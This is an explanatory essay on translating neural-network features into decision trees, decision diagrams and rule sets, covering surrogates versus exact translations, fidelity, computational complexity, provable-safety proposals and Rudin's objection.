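# Translating neural-network features into small decision trees and diagrams: reasons and limits

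## Features, decision trees and decision diagrams

A neural network classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, using many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce a number called its activation. Anyone who has the network can inspect its weights, but there may be millions of them, and they do not show why the network labeled a given photograph "goose". Some researchers therefore replace all or part of a network with a symbolic classifier, which consists of explicit tests and logical combinations of their outcomes. The usual forms are decision trees, decision diagrams and sets of if-then rules, which a person can read in full if they are small.

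### Where the symbolic classifier goes

Most networks arrange their neurons in layers, each of which takes the activations of the layer before it as inputs. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, cut such a network at one layer and write it as two functions applied in turn:

y = g(F(x))

Here x is the input and F is all the layers up to the cut. The output of F, z = F(x), is a list of features. A feature is a quantity that the network computes internally from its input, such as one neuron's activation or a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of them. The function g is the remaining layers, which turn the features into the label y. In LeNet5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Hada and colleagues let F be the first four layers, which yield 800 features, and g the last two. The analyst chooses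 where to cut. Nobody trained F and g separately, and in some designs the boundary between extracting features and classifying them is blurred.

A symbolic classifier can replace the whole network and test the raw input, such as whether a pixel is bright. It can also replace only g, in which case F keeps running and the classifier tests the features. This hybrid shows which features lead to which label, but not what in the photograph makes a feature large or small. Its advantage is that it tests features, which training has already shaped to distinguish the labels, rather than single pixels.

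### A neuron with three inputs

One neuron is enough to show what a translation looks like. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use one with three inputs, A, B and C, each of which is 0 or 1. The weights are 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05. The neuron has a step activation: it outputs 1, or "fires", when the weighted sum reaches a threshold, here 0.52, and outputs 0 otherwise. It therefore fires exactly when

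1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

Three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight cases.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

When C is 0, either A or B is enough to pass the threshold of 0.52. When C is 1, its negative weight roughly cancels one of the other weights, so A and B must both be 1. The formula is therefore (not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B). It gives the neuron's output in every case, but nobody could recover the weights from it, because a neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1 has the same formula.

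### Trees, diagrams and rule sets

A decision tree has a test at each inner node and a label at each leaf. To classify an input, one starts at the root, the top node, and follows the branch that matches each test's outcome until reaching a leaf, which gives the label. One tree for the neuron tests C first and then A on both branches. If C is 0, the neuron fires when A is 1, and a test on B determines the output when A is 0. If C is 1, the neuron stays silent when A is 0, and a test on B determines the output when A is 1. The tree has five tests, one on C and two each on A and B.

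The two tests on B are equivalent, since in both places the neuron fires exactly when B is 1. A decision diagram is a graph of tests like a tree, except that different branches may lead into the same later node. Here both branches can share a single test on B, which leaves four tests. The two tests on A can't be merged, because A = 1 determines the output on one side and A = 0 determines it on the other.

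This diagram is also an ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD. All its variables are yes-or-no, and every path tests them in the same order, though a path may skip some. Once all duplicate parts are merged and all redundant tests removed, a given function has only one OBDD for a given order, so a program can tell whether two classifiers agree on every input by comparing their diagrams. A tree doesn't need a fixed order, so it can test different things in different branches. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* that this can save a lot of space. But when they converted trees that describe automatic controllers into ordered diagrams, the diagram was no larger than the tree in half of the cases, so neither form is always smaller.

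A sentential decision diagram, or SDD, generalizes the OBDD. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) describes an SDD as branching on several variables at once, rather than one, and grouping some combinations of their values. For the neuron, an SDD could branch on A and B together. If both are 1, the neuron fires. If exactly one is 1, it fires when C is 0. If neither is 1, it does not fire. This gains little with three inputs, but for some functions the SDD is exponentially smaller than any OBDD.

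Each node in the trees and OBDDs above tests a single variable. A node in an oblique tree can test a weighted sum of several features against a threshold, so the three-input neuron is already an oblique tree with one node. Such trees can be very shallow, but each node is harder to understand, since a reader cannot take in a sum of a thousand terms. Hada and colleagues therefore use sparse oblique trees, in which most of the weights are zero.

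A rule set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, and an input gets the positive label if it satisfies at least one of them. Any tree can be converted into rules, because each path from the root to a leaf is a conjunction of conditions. Three paths in the neuron's tree end in firing. A slightly shorter set of rules is equivalent, with the neuron firing if any of these holds: A and not C; B and not C; A and B. Some methods also allow "m-of-n" rules, which hold when at least m of n listed conditions do. A single rule of this kind describes the neuron: at least two of A, B and not-C.

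Researchers measure the size of a symbolic classifier by its number of nodes, its depth (the number of tests on the longest path), the number of features it uses, the number of nonzero weights, or the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule. The forms below all compute the same function of three variables.

| Form | Tests or rules | Depth | What each one contains |
|---|---|---|---|
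| Decision tree | 5 tests | 3 | one variable |
| OBDD | 4 tests | 3 | one variable |
| Oblique tree | 1 test | 1 | three nonzero weights |
| Rule set | 3 rules | – | two conditions |
| m-of-n rule | 1 rule | – | three conditions |

The oblique tree has one fifth as many nodes as the ordinary one, but few readers would call it five times simpler, so a node count means little unless the kind of test is also stated. Three inputs are also too few to show how size grows. For a neuron with real-valued weights, the general upper bound on the size of its OBDD rises exponentially with the number of inputs.

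### From activations to yes-or-no tests

The example works neatly because a step activation is already 0 or 1. Most current networks use other functions. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs the sum minus the threshold, or 0 if that difference is negative. The older sigmoid gives a value between 0 and 1. To use such a feature in a tree or diagram, one records only whether its value z is greater than a cut-off t.

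The comparison discards how far z is from t. If the three-input neuron had a ReLU, its activations in the four cases where it fires would be 0.43, 0.53, 0.63 and 1.58. The test "greater than 0" gives the same yes for all four. If a neuron in the next layer responds only when it receives more than 1, it would respond in one of the four cases, but that case could not be identified from the yes alone. A second test, "greater than 1", fixes this but adds another variable. The two variables are not independent, because any value greater than 1 is also greater than 0, and a diagram that treats them as independent may contain paths that no input can follow. Chakraborty and colleagues had the same problem with temperatures, where a path could require a temperature to be at most 19 but not at most 20, and they added a step that finds and deletes such paths.

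Shi and colleagues avoid the loss by using only networks with 0-or-1 inputs and step activations. The loss comes later in oblique trees than in ordinary ones, because a node adds up the real values before applying the cut-off to the total.

### Exact translations and surrogates

A symbolic classifier T is an exact translation of a network f if T(x) = f(x) for every possible input x. Every form in the table above is an exact translation of the neuron. A surrogate is a symbolic classifier fitted to imitate a network, with no guarantee of agreement on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes intermediate methods that require exact agreement only on plausible inputs. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that the classic ways of extracting rules from an already trained network leave an unavoidable gap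 between the rules and the network. That is fair for fitted rules, but not for every translation made after training, since Shi and colleagues translate their trained networks exactly.

The best-known early surrogate is TREPAN, a mid-1990s algorithm that Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It trains a decision tree on the network's answers instead of the correct labels. When a tree learns from a fixed set of examples, few of them reach the lower nodes. TREPAN therefore generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to a node and runs the network on them, so that it always has at least 1,000 cases before choosing the next test. It first extends the tree at the node with the largest disagreement with the network, weighted by the share of inputs that reach that node. Craven and Shavlik stopped growing the tree at 15 inner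 nodes.

They scored the trees on fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is the share of inputs from a stated distribution, usually a held-out test set, on which the surrogate and the network give the same output. Accuracy is the share on which a classifier gives the correct label. On heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. On a task of recognizing promoters, a kind of control region in DNA, the tree was right on 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network on only 85.7%. Zhou (2004) explains in *Rule Extraction* that wherever the network makes a mistake, the surrogate must either copy it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Zhou therefore advises ignoring fidelity when the goal is a good readable classifier and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports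 linear surrogates that closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the data worse than the network did, in some cases worse than a linear model trained on the data directly.

High fidelity does not show how the network works either. Suppose that A and B always have the same value in the test data for the three-input neuron. On that data, the neuron fires exactly when A is 1, so the one-test surrogate "fire if A" has a fidelity of 100%. But the neuron also depends on B and C. When A is 1, B is 0 and C is 1, the surrogate fires and the neuron does not. Over all eight inputs, equally weighted, the surrogate's fidelity is 75%. Faithfulness is a stricter standard that measures how well an account matches what the network relies on and how it would behave under changes. An exact translation meets this standard for changes to the input, but it need not describe the steps inside the network.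 Some recent work tests outputs and internal steps separately. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a surrogate to match the model's outputs and also to hold up when the experimenters disable parts of the model that the surrogate does not mention.

### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Researchers began turning neural networks into rules soon after networks came into wide use. The systematic review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) dates the first method to 1988 and finds many papers in the 1990s, then a decline and a recent revival. One early approach searched each neuron's weights for combinations of inputs that make the neuron fire. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) notes that n inputs allow about 3ⁿ combinations, because a rule can require each input to be true, require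 it to be false, or leave it out. Twenty inputs already give 3.5 billion. Rules from deeper networks were also harder to read, because the rules for one layer refer to the layer below, and a reader has to follow the whole chain down to the input.

TREPAN needs no such search, and Craven and Shavlik presented it as a method that scales to large networks. The networks they used were tiny by later standards, with 13 to 64 input variables and a single hidden layer (the neurons between input and output) of at most 40 neurons. The trees were also small. On congressional voting records, they averaged 11.2 inner nodes, against 20.1 for trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data. But TREPAN uses m-of-n tests, which can each contain several conditions, and the average number of conditions per tree was 20.8 for TREPAN and 20.1 for C4.5.

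Hada and colleagues think that surrogates of this period looked good because the problems were easy, since a tree trained directly on the data was already not far behind the network. This fits the voting records, where C4.5 reached 89.2% accuracy and the network 92.2%, but not the heart-disease records, where C4.5 reached only 71.0%, more than 13 points below the network. They also say that trees that test one variable at a time are too inaccurate to imitate a network whose input is thousands of pixels or features, which is a more convincing explanation for what came after. In *Rule Extraction*, Craven and Shavlik (1999) themselves judged that the field had had less impact than it should have.

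## The reasons for translating features into symbolic classifiers

Researchers translate networks for four different purposes:

- A person should be able to work through a decision by hand.
- A program should be able to answer questions that take too long to answer from the network itself, such as which parts of an input suffice for a decision, or how many inputs receive a given label.
- Someone should be able to prove that the classifier has a certain property on every input.
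- An analyst should be able to find a fault, such as reliance on the background of a photograph, and correct it.

A translation can suit one purpose but not another. A human reader needs a small classifier, but a program can process a diagram with a million nodes if the diagram has the right structure.

### Following a decision by hand

The usual name for this goal is simulatability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considers a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. No kind of model is automatically simulatable, and Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

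A decision tree with ten tests on every path has 1,023 tests in total, but each decision uses only ten. A doctor checking one diagnosis needs short paths, while a regulator who wants to know how the classifier treats patients in general has to read the whole tree. Limiting the depth keeps the paths short and the tree small, which is how *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) makes its decision trees simulatable.

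Researchers often translate features into symbolic classifiers for medical use, because hospitals have to be able to audit decisions. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, trained a network on breast cancer records with 30 measurements each, fitted a tree to the network and turned the tree's paths into 14 rules. They then discarded the rules that contributed least, and the remaining four were right on 92% of test cases, compared with 94% for the network. On diabetes records, eight rules were right 73% of the time and the network 77%. A clinician can check four or eight rules against a patient's record by hand.

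Testing whether people can follow a given classifier requires experiments with people, which are slow and costly. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose an automated substitute in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They take an explanation that assigns an effect to each feature, add up the effects to get a prediction, and measure how well such predictions match the model's on unseen data. They acknowledge that this measures how much information the explanation holds, not how much a person understands. A decision tree already makes predictions, so for a tree the same test measures fidelity.

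### Short reasons for every decision

*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) gives a criterion for the interpretability of classifiers with yes-or-no inputs that needs no human judge. It uses two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values fix the decision, whatever values the other features take. A reason for change is a set of features that would alter the decision if their values changed. By this criterion, a family of classifiers is interpretable if there is some number k such that every decision has a sufficient reason and a reason for change of at most k features each.

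A tree of depth k meets this criterion, because the tests on the path to a leaf form a sufficient reason of at most k features. Short sufficient reasons also guarantee short reasons for change. If inputs v and w have opposite labels, the label of w has a sufficient reason of at most k features. Copying the values of those features from w into v gives v the label of w, so at most k changes are enough. The converse is false. A classifier that reports whether the number of 1s in its input is even changes its answer whenever any single feature changes, but every sufficient reason for its answer includes all the features.

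Among commonly used classifiers, only trees whose depth stays below a small constant are guaranteed to have short reasons, meaning small sets of features that suffice for a decision. Linear classifiers, decision lists and neural networks may all need reasons that grow in proportion to the number of inputs. But some classifiers have reasons shorter than the depth of any tree that represents them. The three-input neuron, for example, fires when at least two of A, B and not-C hold, so two features always suffice for a decision, although every tree for it has a path with three tests.

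Short reasons also limit how many reasons are needed to cover every decision. Cooper and colleagues prove that 2kᵏ are enough, however many inputs there are. That is 8 reasons for k = 2, 54 for k = 3 and 6,250 for k = 5, so a classifier can have a short reason for each decision and still be too large for anyone to read in full.

### Questions that a program can answer

Chubarian and Turán point out in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers* that the user of a classifier can be another program instead of a person, in which case a good representation is one that lets the program do its work efficiently.

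*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives an example with university admissions. The classifier receives four yes-or-no facts about an applicant: whether they have work experience, are applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam, and have good grades. It calculates with probabilities, but with yes-or-no inputs this amounts to comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, as the three-input neuron does. It admits 6 of the 16 possible applicants. For an applicant with all four points in their favor, work experience and good grades are a sufficient reason for admission. An applicant with only good grades is rejected, but would be admitted if they also had work experience.

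With four facts, a reader can find all this in a table of 16 rows, but a table for 100 facts would have about 10³⁰ rows. If the classifier is represented as an OBDD, a program can still count the admitted applicants in time proportional to the size of the diagram.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard such questions are to answer for different classifiers. The decision diagrams they studied test each variable at most once on any path, a class that includes OBDDs and ordinary decision trees.

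| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes to this input alter the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these features suffice for the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a positive label? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

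"Polynomial" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size. Nobody knows a polynomial method for the other entries, and most researchers believe none exists. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder than the NP-complete ones. These results describe the worst case, so the problems may be easier for a particular trained network.

A single neuron with many input variables is one node of an oblique tree and fits on one line, yet counting the inputs it classifies as positive is as hard as for a whole network. An OBDD with a million nodes is unreadable, but a program can do this count in a single pass. Small size is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a classifier easy for a program to analyze. The form that suits one question may also not suit another, since finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision is easier with the neuron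 than with the diagram.

The table does not show how hard it is to obtain the diagram. Shih and colleagues prove that translating even their simple probabilistic classifiers into ordered diagrams is NP-hard, so some of the difficulty moves from answering questions to translating the classifier. Translation can still be worthwhile if the same diagram is used to answer many questions, such as which pixels suffice for a network to recognize a digit.

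The answers can also be too long for people, or too narrow when the features are numbers. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes how to compute a formula that captures the complete reason for a decision, in time proportional to the size of the OBDD, but notes that such formulas can be too complex to interpret. In one of its examples, a tree gives the label "yes" to a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. The complete reason only repeats the intervals that contain these values, an age of at least 40 and an index from 27 to 30. A newer kind of reason is more informative: the person is at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25.

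### Properties that hold for every input

A university might want to be certain that passing the entrance exam never causes an applicant to be rejected. It can be certain if its classifier is monotone, meaning that changing any feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from positive to negative. Monotonicity is hard to decide from the probabilities in the classifier of Shih and colleagues, but a program can decide it from an OBDD in time that grows with the square of the diagram's size. The program can therefore establish that the admissions classifier is monotone without anyone reading the diagram.

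The result carries over to the original classifier only if the translation is exact. A surrogate with 99.9% fidelity may be monotone while the network is not, because the violations may lie among the inputs on which the two disagree. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, consider exact equality overkill, since real data occupy only a tiny part of the input space. That is reasonable for reading typical decisions but a poor basis for a proof, which is meant to cover even the inputs that nobody thought to test.

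The other option is to deploy the surrogate instead of the network, so that anything proved about the surrogate holds for the system in use. Alsowail and colleagues do this by compiling their rules into a new network that cannot make a prediction outside the rules. They call the whole process an exact translation in places, but they also explain that only the step from tree to rules is exact. Their guarantee therefore covers the new network, not the original.

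### Finding and correcting faults

Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The predictions matched the data, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, but a doctor who read "asthma lowers the risk" would notice it at once.

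Hada and colleagues found a possible fault of this kind in VGG16, a network for recognizing objects in photographs. They fitted a tree to its features with one leaf for each of 16 classes, and the branches seemed to group the classes by the objects' surroundings. Airliners shared a branch with school buses and sports cars. Ships were grouped with killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs, while goldfish, which the training photographs show in bowls, were on their own. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road. They did not report testing such photographs or change the network to remove the dependence on surroundings.

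Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán came closer to correcting a fault. In a network that classifies pictures of clothing, they traced the distinction between shoes and bags to neurons that respond to particular areas, such as the gap at the front of a shoe, where a bag would have a corner. They used this to edit a misclassified picture so that the network labeled it correctly. But they did not change the network itself, so there is better evidence that translation helps find faults than that it helps correct them.

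A surrogate can be inexact and incomplete for this purpose, because the analyst needs it only to find possible faults and can then check them on the network itself.

### Why features and not raw inputs

Training makes the classes easier to separate by their features, so a tree that tests features should be smaller than an equally accurate tree that tests pixels. Hada and colleagues found this with handwritten digits. Their best tree on LeNet5's features had 27 nodes and an error of 1.46%, while the same type of tree on pixels had 75 nodes and an error of 5.69%. The network's error was 0.61%.

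Easier separation is only part of the explanation, because the network's individual neurons matter too. In a control experiment with VGG16, Hada and colleagues rotated the features, which mixes them all together without losing information. An oblique tree free to use many features did as well as before, because a weighted sum can undo the mixing. When they forced the tree to use few features, its error rose to 11.3%, well above the error on the original features. The original features allow a sparse tree because small groups of neurons go with particular classes.

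This approach leaves the layers before the cut unexplained. Cutting the network later makes the rest easier to imitate, but the imitation then explains less. If the cut came after the final label, the tree would only repeat that label. The tree's tests may also mean nothing to the reader. Lipton distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which requires every input and parameter to have an intuitive meaning, as in "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A person can work through a test on the activations of thirty neurons, but Hada and colleagues concede that nobody has a systematic understanding of what such features represent. Queries and proofs have the same limit, since their results are about activations until someone connects those activations to the input.

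In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) thought it wise to give up on understanding individual neurons, because the effect of one neuron depends on all the others in its layer, and because a network can base reliable decisions on many weak regularities, some of them accidents of the training data. Instead, they trained a tree to imitate the network's whole function from pixels to labels. The tree reaches its outputs by steps unrelated to the network's.

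Each node of Frosst and Hinton's tree computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and converts it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. The output comes from the leaf with the highest probability. Displaying a node's weights as a picture shows, for instance, that a node that separates 3s from 8s responds to the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. A tree of depth 8 classified 94.45% of digits correctly when they trained it on the correct labels alone, and 96.76% when they added the network's predictions. The network reached 99.21%. The gap was much wider on a set of numerical descriptions of letters, where the tree reached 81.0% and the networks whose predictions it was trained on reached 95.9%.

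The tree on features lost less than one percentage point of accuracy relative to its network, and the tree on pixels lost about two and a half, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the two approaches used different networks. But every part of Frosst and Hinton's pixel tree can be inspected. They also intended it to replace the network, so it did not matter to them whether it worked in the same way as the network.

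### The safety case

Some researchers want to apply the argument from proof to much more powerful systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that advanced AI should run only as code that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. They expect that this code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

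Tegmark and Omohundro propose separating learning from running. Networks learn well because their output varies smoothly with their weights, so training can improve the weights in small steps. This advantage no longer matters after training, when an ordinary program could carry out the same computation. Developers would therefore use networks to discover an algorithm, extract it as code, prove that the code is safe, and run only the code. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker of only 300 lines. An untrusted AI could write both the code and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker and people control the specification.

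They argue that no other approach can guarantee control. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. This is correct in principle, but a proof may be too long for anyone to find. Even a proof that is found protects only against what the specification covers.

Extraction is the step relevant to trees and diagrams, which are among the simplest forms of checkable code. Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to extract code from a network. An AI could write down its own knowledge as a program, but they worry that this may require human-level general intelligence, and that safeguards would then come too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's weights and recover the algorithm. They conjecture that the resulting code would be as efficient as the network, but the exponential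 upper bound for a single neuron's OBDD is a reason for caution.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use interpretable models from the start for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, so that nobody needs such translations. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, Rudin says, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. If a surrogate model agrees with the original in 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and users can trust neither model. When something goes wrong, they have two models to examine instead of one.

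A user can tell when the two models disagree by running both on the case at hand, but it is harder to tell when they agree for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

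Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and Rudin's team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, and accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. Even there, some interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy.

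The objection has little force against a translation that replaces the network. Frosst and Hinton discard the network after training, and Tegmark and Omohundro propose to do the same. Rudin says one could do this with a perfect explanation. Training a network and then translating it can also produce a more accurate readable model than training one directly. This added more than two points to the accuracy of Frosst and Hinton's digit tree, and in Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease experiment, the tree that learned from the network beat the one that learned from the data by almost 11 points. Perfect agreement also need not make the original model interpretable, contrary to what Rudin assumes, because an exact diagram may be far too large to read. Such a diagram can still be useful for queries and proofs.

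If the network stays in use, defenders of translation have to argue that an imperfect explanation is better than none. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) points out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these, too, often do not match how the experts reached their judgments. It cites an experiment in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its input changed, and another in which radiologists with highlighted X-ray images were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar comparison with human experts and calls for systematic validation of explanations.

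These replies support some of the four purposes more than others. The X-ray result concerns highlighted images, not trees, and Hatherley and colleagues also report a study in which empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. A rough account may help a doctor anticipate a network's output or an analyst look for faults, but it is not enough for a guarantee about every input. To answer the charge that they explain only the imitation, Hada and colleagues test their findings on the network itself.

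## Proofs about exact translation and its size

A guarantee about every input requires an exact translation. If all the input variables are yes-or-no, an exact translation always exists, because a tree can test every variable in turn and have a leaf for each combination. For a black-and-white image of 256 pixels, that tree would have 2²⁵⁶ leaves, or about 10⁷⁷. The proofs are therefore mostly about how small an exact translation can be and how large it sometimes has to be.

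### Turning a neuron into an OBDD

Shi and colleagues translate a network with 0-or-1 inputs and step activations by turning each neuron into an OBDD, connecting the OBDDs into a circuit, and converting the circuit into an SDD.

*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) introduced the method for neurons. It was developed for simple probabilistic classifiers, but it works for any classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The method sets the inputs one at a time. After the first few are set, the remaining decision is a smaller neuron that keeps the weights of the remaining inputs. Its threshold is the old one minus the weighted sum of the inputs already set. When two branches leave equivalent smaller neurons, they can lead to the same node.

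For example, a neuron with 20 inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 10 fires when at least ten inputs are 1. The first five inputs have 32 combinations, but their sum can only range from 0 to 5, so six nodes are enough to test the sixth input. The whole OBDD has 110 tests. An ordinary decision tree cannot share nodes and needs at least 184,756 leaves. When exactly ten inputs are 1, the tree has to test all ten before it reaches a leaf, because the neuron would not fire if any of them were 0. Each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten inputs out of 20 therefore needs its own leaf.

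Partial sums rarely coincide when the weights are arbitrary real numbers, but branches can still merge, because two smaller neurons are equivalent if the same sums of their remaining inputs reach their thresholds. If m inputs remain, they have at most 2ᵐ different sums, so there are at most 2ᵐ + 1 different neurons. If the algorithm has already set i inputs, there are also at most 2ⁱ branches. The number of nodes at each level cannot exceed the smaller of these two limits, which is largest halfway down, at about 2^(n/2) for a neuron with n inputs. Adding up the levels gives a bound of O(2^(n/2)) nodes, where O means "up to a constant factor". *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions*, by Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, proves a bound of the same order, both for a given order of the variables and for an order that suits the function.

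For 256 inputs, this bound is 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. That is far below 2²⁵⁶ but still far too many nodes to store.

### Precision and the size of the weights

The bound is much lower if the weights and the threshold are small integers. Let W be the sum of their absolute values. Every remaining threshold is then also an integer, and Shi and colleagues count at most 2W possible values. A program can fill in a table with one row per input and one column per threshold, where each cell is a possible node. The threshold stays the same if the next input is 0 and changes by that input's weight if it is 1, so the program can directly find the two cells in the next row that each node leads to. It therefore builds an OBDD with O(nW) nodes in O(nW) time.

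If a neuron with 256 inputs has weights and a threshold between −99 and 99, W is at most 257 × 99 = 25,443, so nW is at most about 6.5 million. An ordinary computer can store a diagram of that size.

To use this method for real-valued weights, one multiplies them all by a constant, such as 100, and drops the remaining decimals. Each additional digit kept makes W ten times larger. With seven digits, roughly the precision of the 32-bit numbers many networks use for their weights, nW is about 660 billion. With 34 digits, nW exceeds 2¹²⁸, so the general bound is better. Computer scientists call such a method pseudo-polynomial because the computation it requires grows in proportion to the numbers themselves, but exponentially with their number of digits.

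Cutting off decimals also changes the neuron. The OBDD exactly translates the rounded neuron, but the original neuron may give a different output when its weighted sum is close to the threshold.

Large weights do not always lead to a large OBDD. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on, the weighted sum is the number that the inputs spell in binary. An OBDD can compare this number with the threshold by starting at the largest digit, so it needs at most one test node per input, although W is about 2ⁿ. But some neurons have no small OBDD under any variable order. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, cite a proof that the size is exponential in the worst case. *Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions* gives a lower bound of the form n·2^(cn^(1−ε)) and shows that ranking the variables by weight is not enough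 to find a good order. The O(nW) bound implies that the weights of these neurons must grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

Shih and colleagues proved that compiling such classifiers is NP-hard. Encoding a puzzle about sums as a neuron shows why. An example is whether some of the numbers 12, 19, 35, 41 and 58 add up to exactly 90. The neuron has these five numbers as weights, an extra input of weight 1, and a threshold of 91. The extra input changes the output only when the weights of the other active inputs add up to exactly 90. A fully reduced OBDD omits any input that never affects the output, so the puzzle has a solution exactly when the extra input appears in the diagram. A fast compiler for all neurons would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and the general puzzle is NP-complete.

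The exponential size alone rules out a fast compiler, without any unproven assumption, because a program cannot write down exponentially many nodes in polynomial time. The puzzle result assumes that P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time method can always tell whether a neuron's input matters, even one that never builds a diagram.

Chubarian and colleagues conclude that efficient compilation has to be approximate, which they find natural because learned models are already approximations. One way to approximate is to limit the neuron's precision. The OBDD then exactly represents the limited-precision neuron, and if that neuron is the one deployed, proofs about the diagram hold for the system in use.

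### From neurons to a network

The second step joins the neurons' OBDDs. A node that tests X and leads to f₁ if X is 1 and to f₀ if X is 0 is equivalent to the formula

(X and f₁) or (not X and f₀)

An OBDD is therefore also a circuit of and-gates, or-gates and inverters. In the first layer, X is an input of the network, while in later layers it is the output of an earlier neuron, whose circuit supplies it. Some image networks also have max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each patch. When all values are 0 or 1, the largest is 1 if any of them is 1, so max-pooling becomes an or-gate.

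The resulting circuit is about as large as all the neurons' OBDDs together and gives the network's output on every input, but it is not much easier to analyze than the network. Suppose one hidden neuron computes "A and B", another computes "A or B", and the output neuron fires when the second fires and the first does not. The first does not fire for 3 of the 4 inputs, and the second fires for 3 of 4. A program that treated the two as independent would multiply these shares and calculate that the network fires for 9/16 of inputs. The correct share is 1/2, because both neurons depend on A and B.

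Multiplying the counts of the parts that feed an and-gate is correct only if those parts share no variables, a property called decomposability. For an or-gate, a program can add the counts if no input makes more than one part 1, a property called determinism, but it also has to correct for variables that appear in only one part. If a circuit has both properties, a program can count in a single pass. OBDDs and SDDs have both, but a circuit made by connecting OBDDs generally does not.

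The third step restores these properties. The compiler starts with a trivial SDD for each input of the network. It then goes through the circuit from the inputs to the output, combining the SDDs that feed each gate into a new SDD, until it has one SDD for the whole network. Negating an SDD takes time proportional to its size, and combining two SDDs of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s × t.

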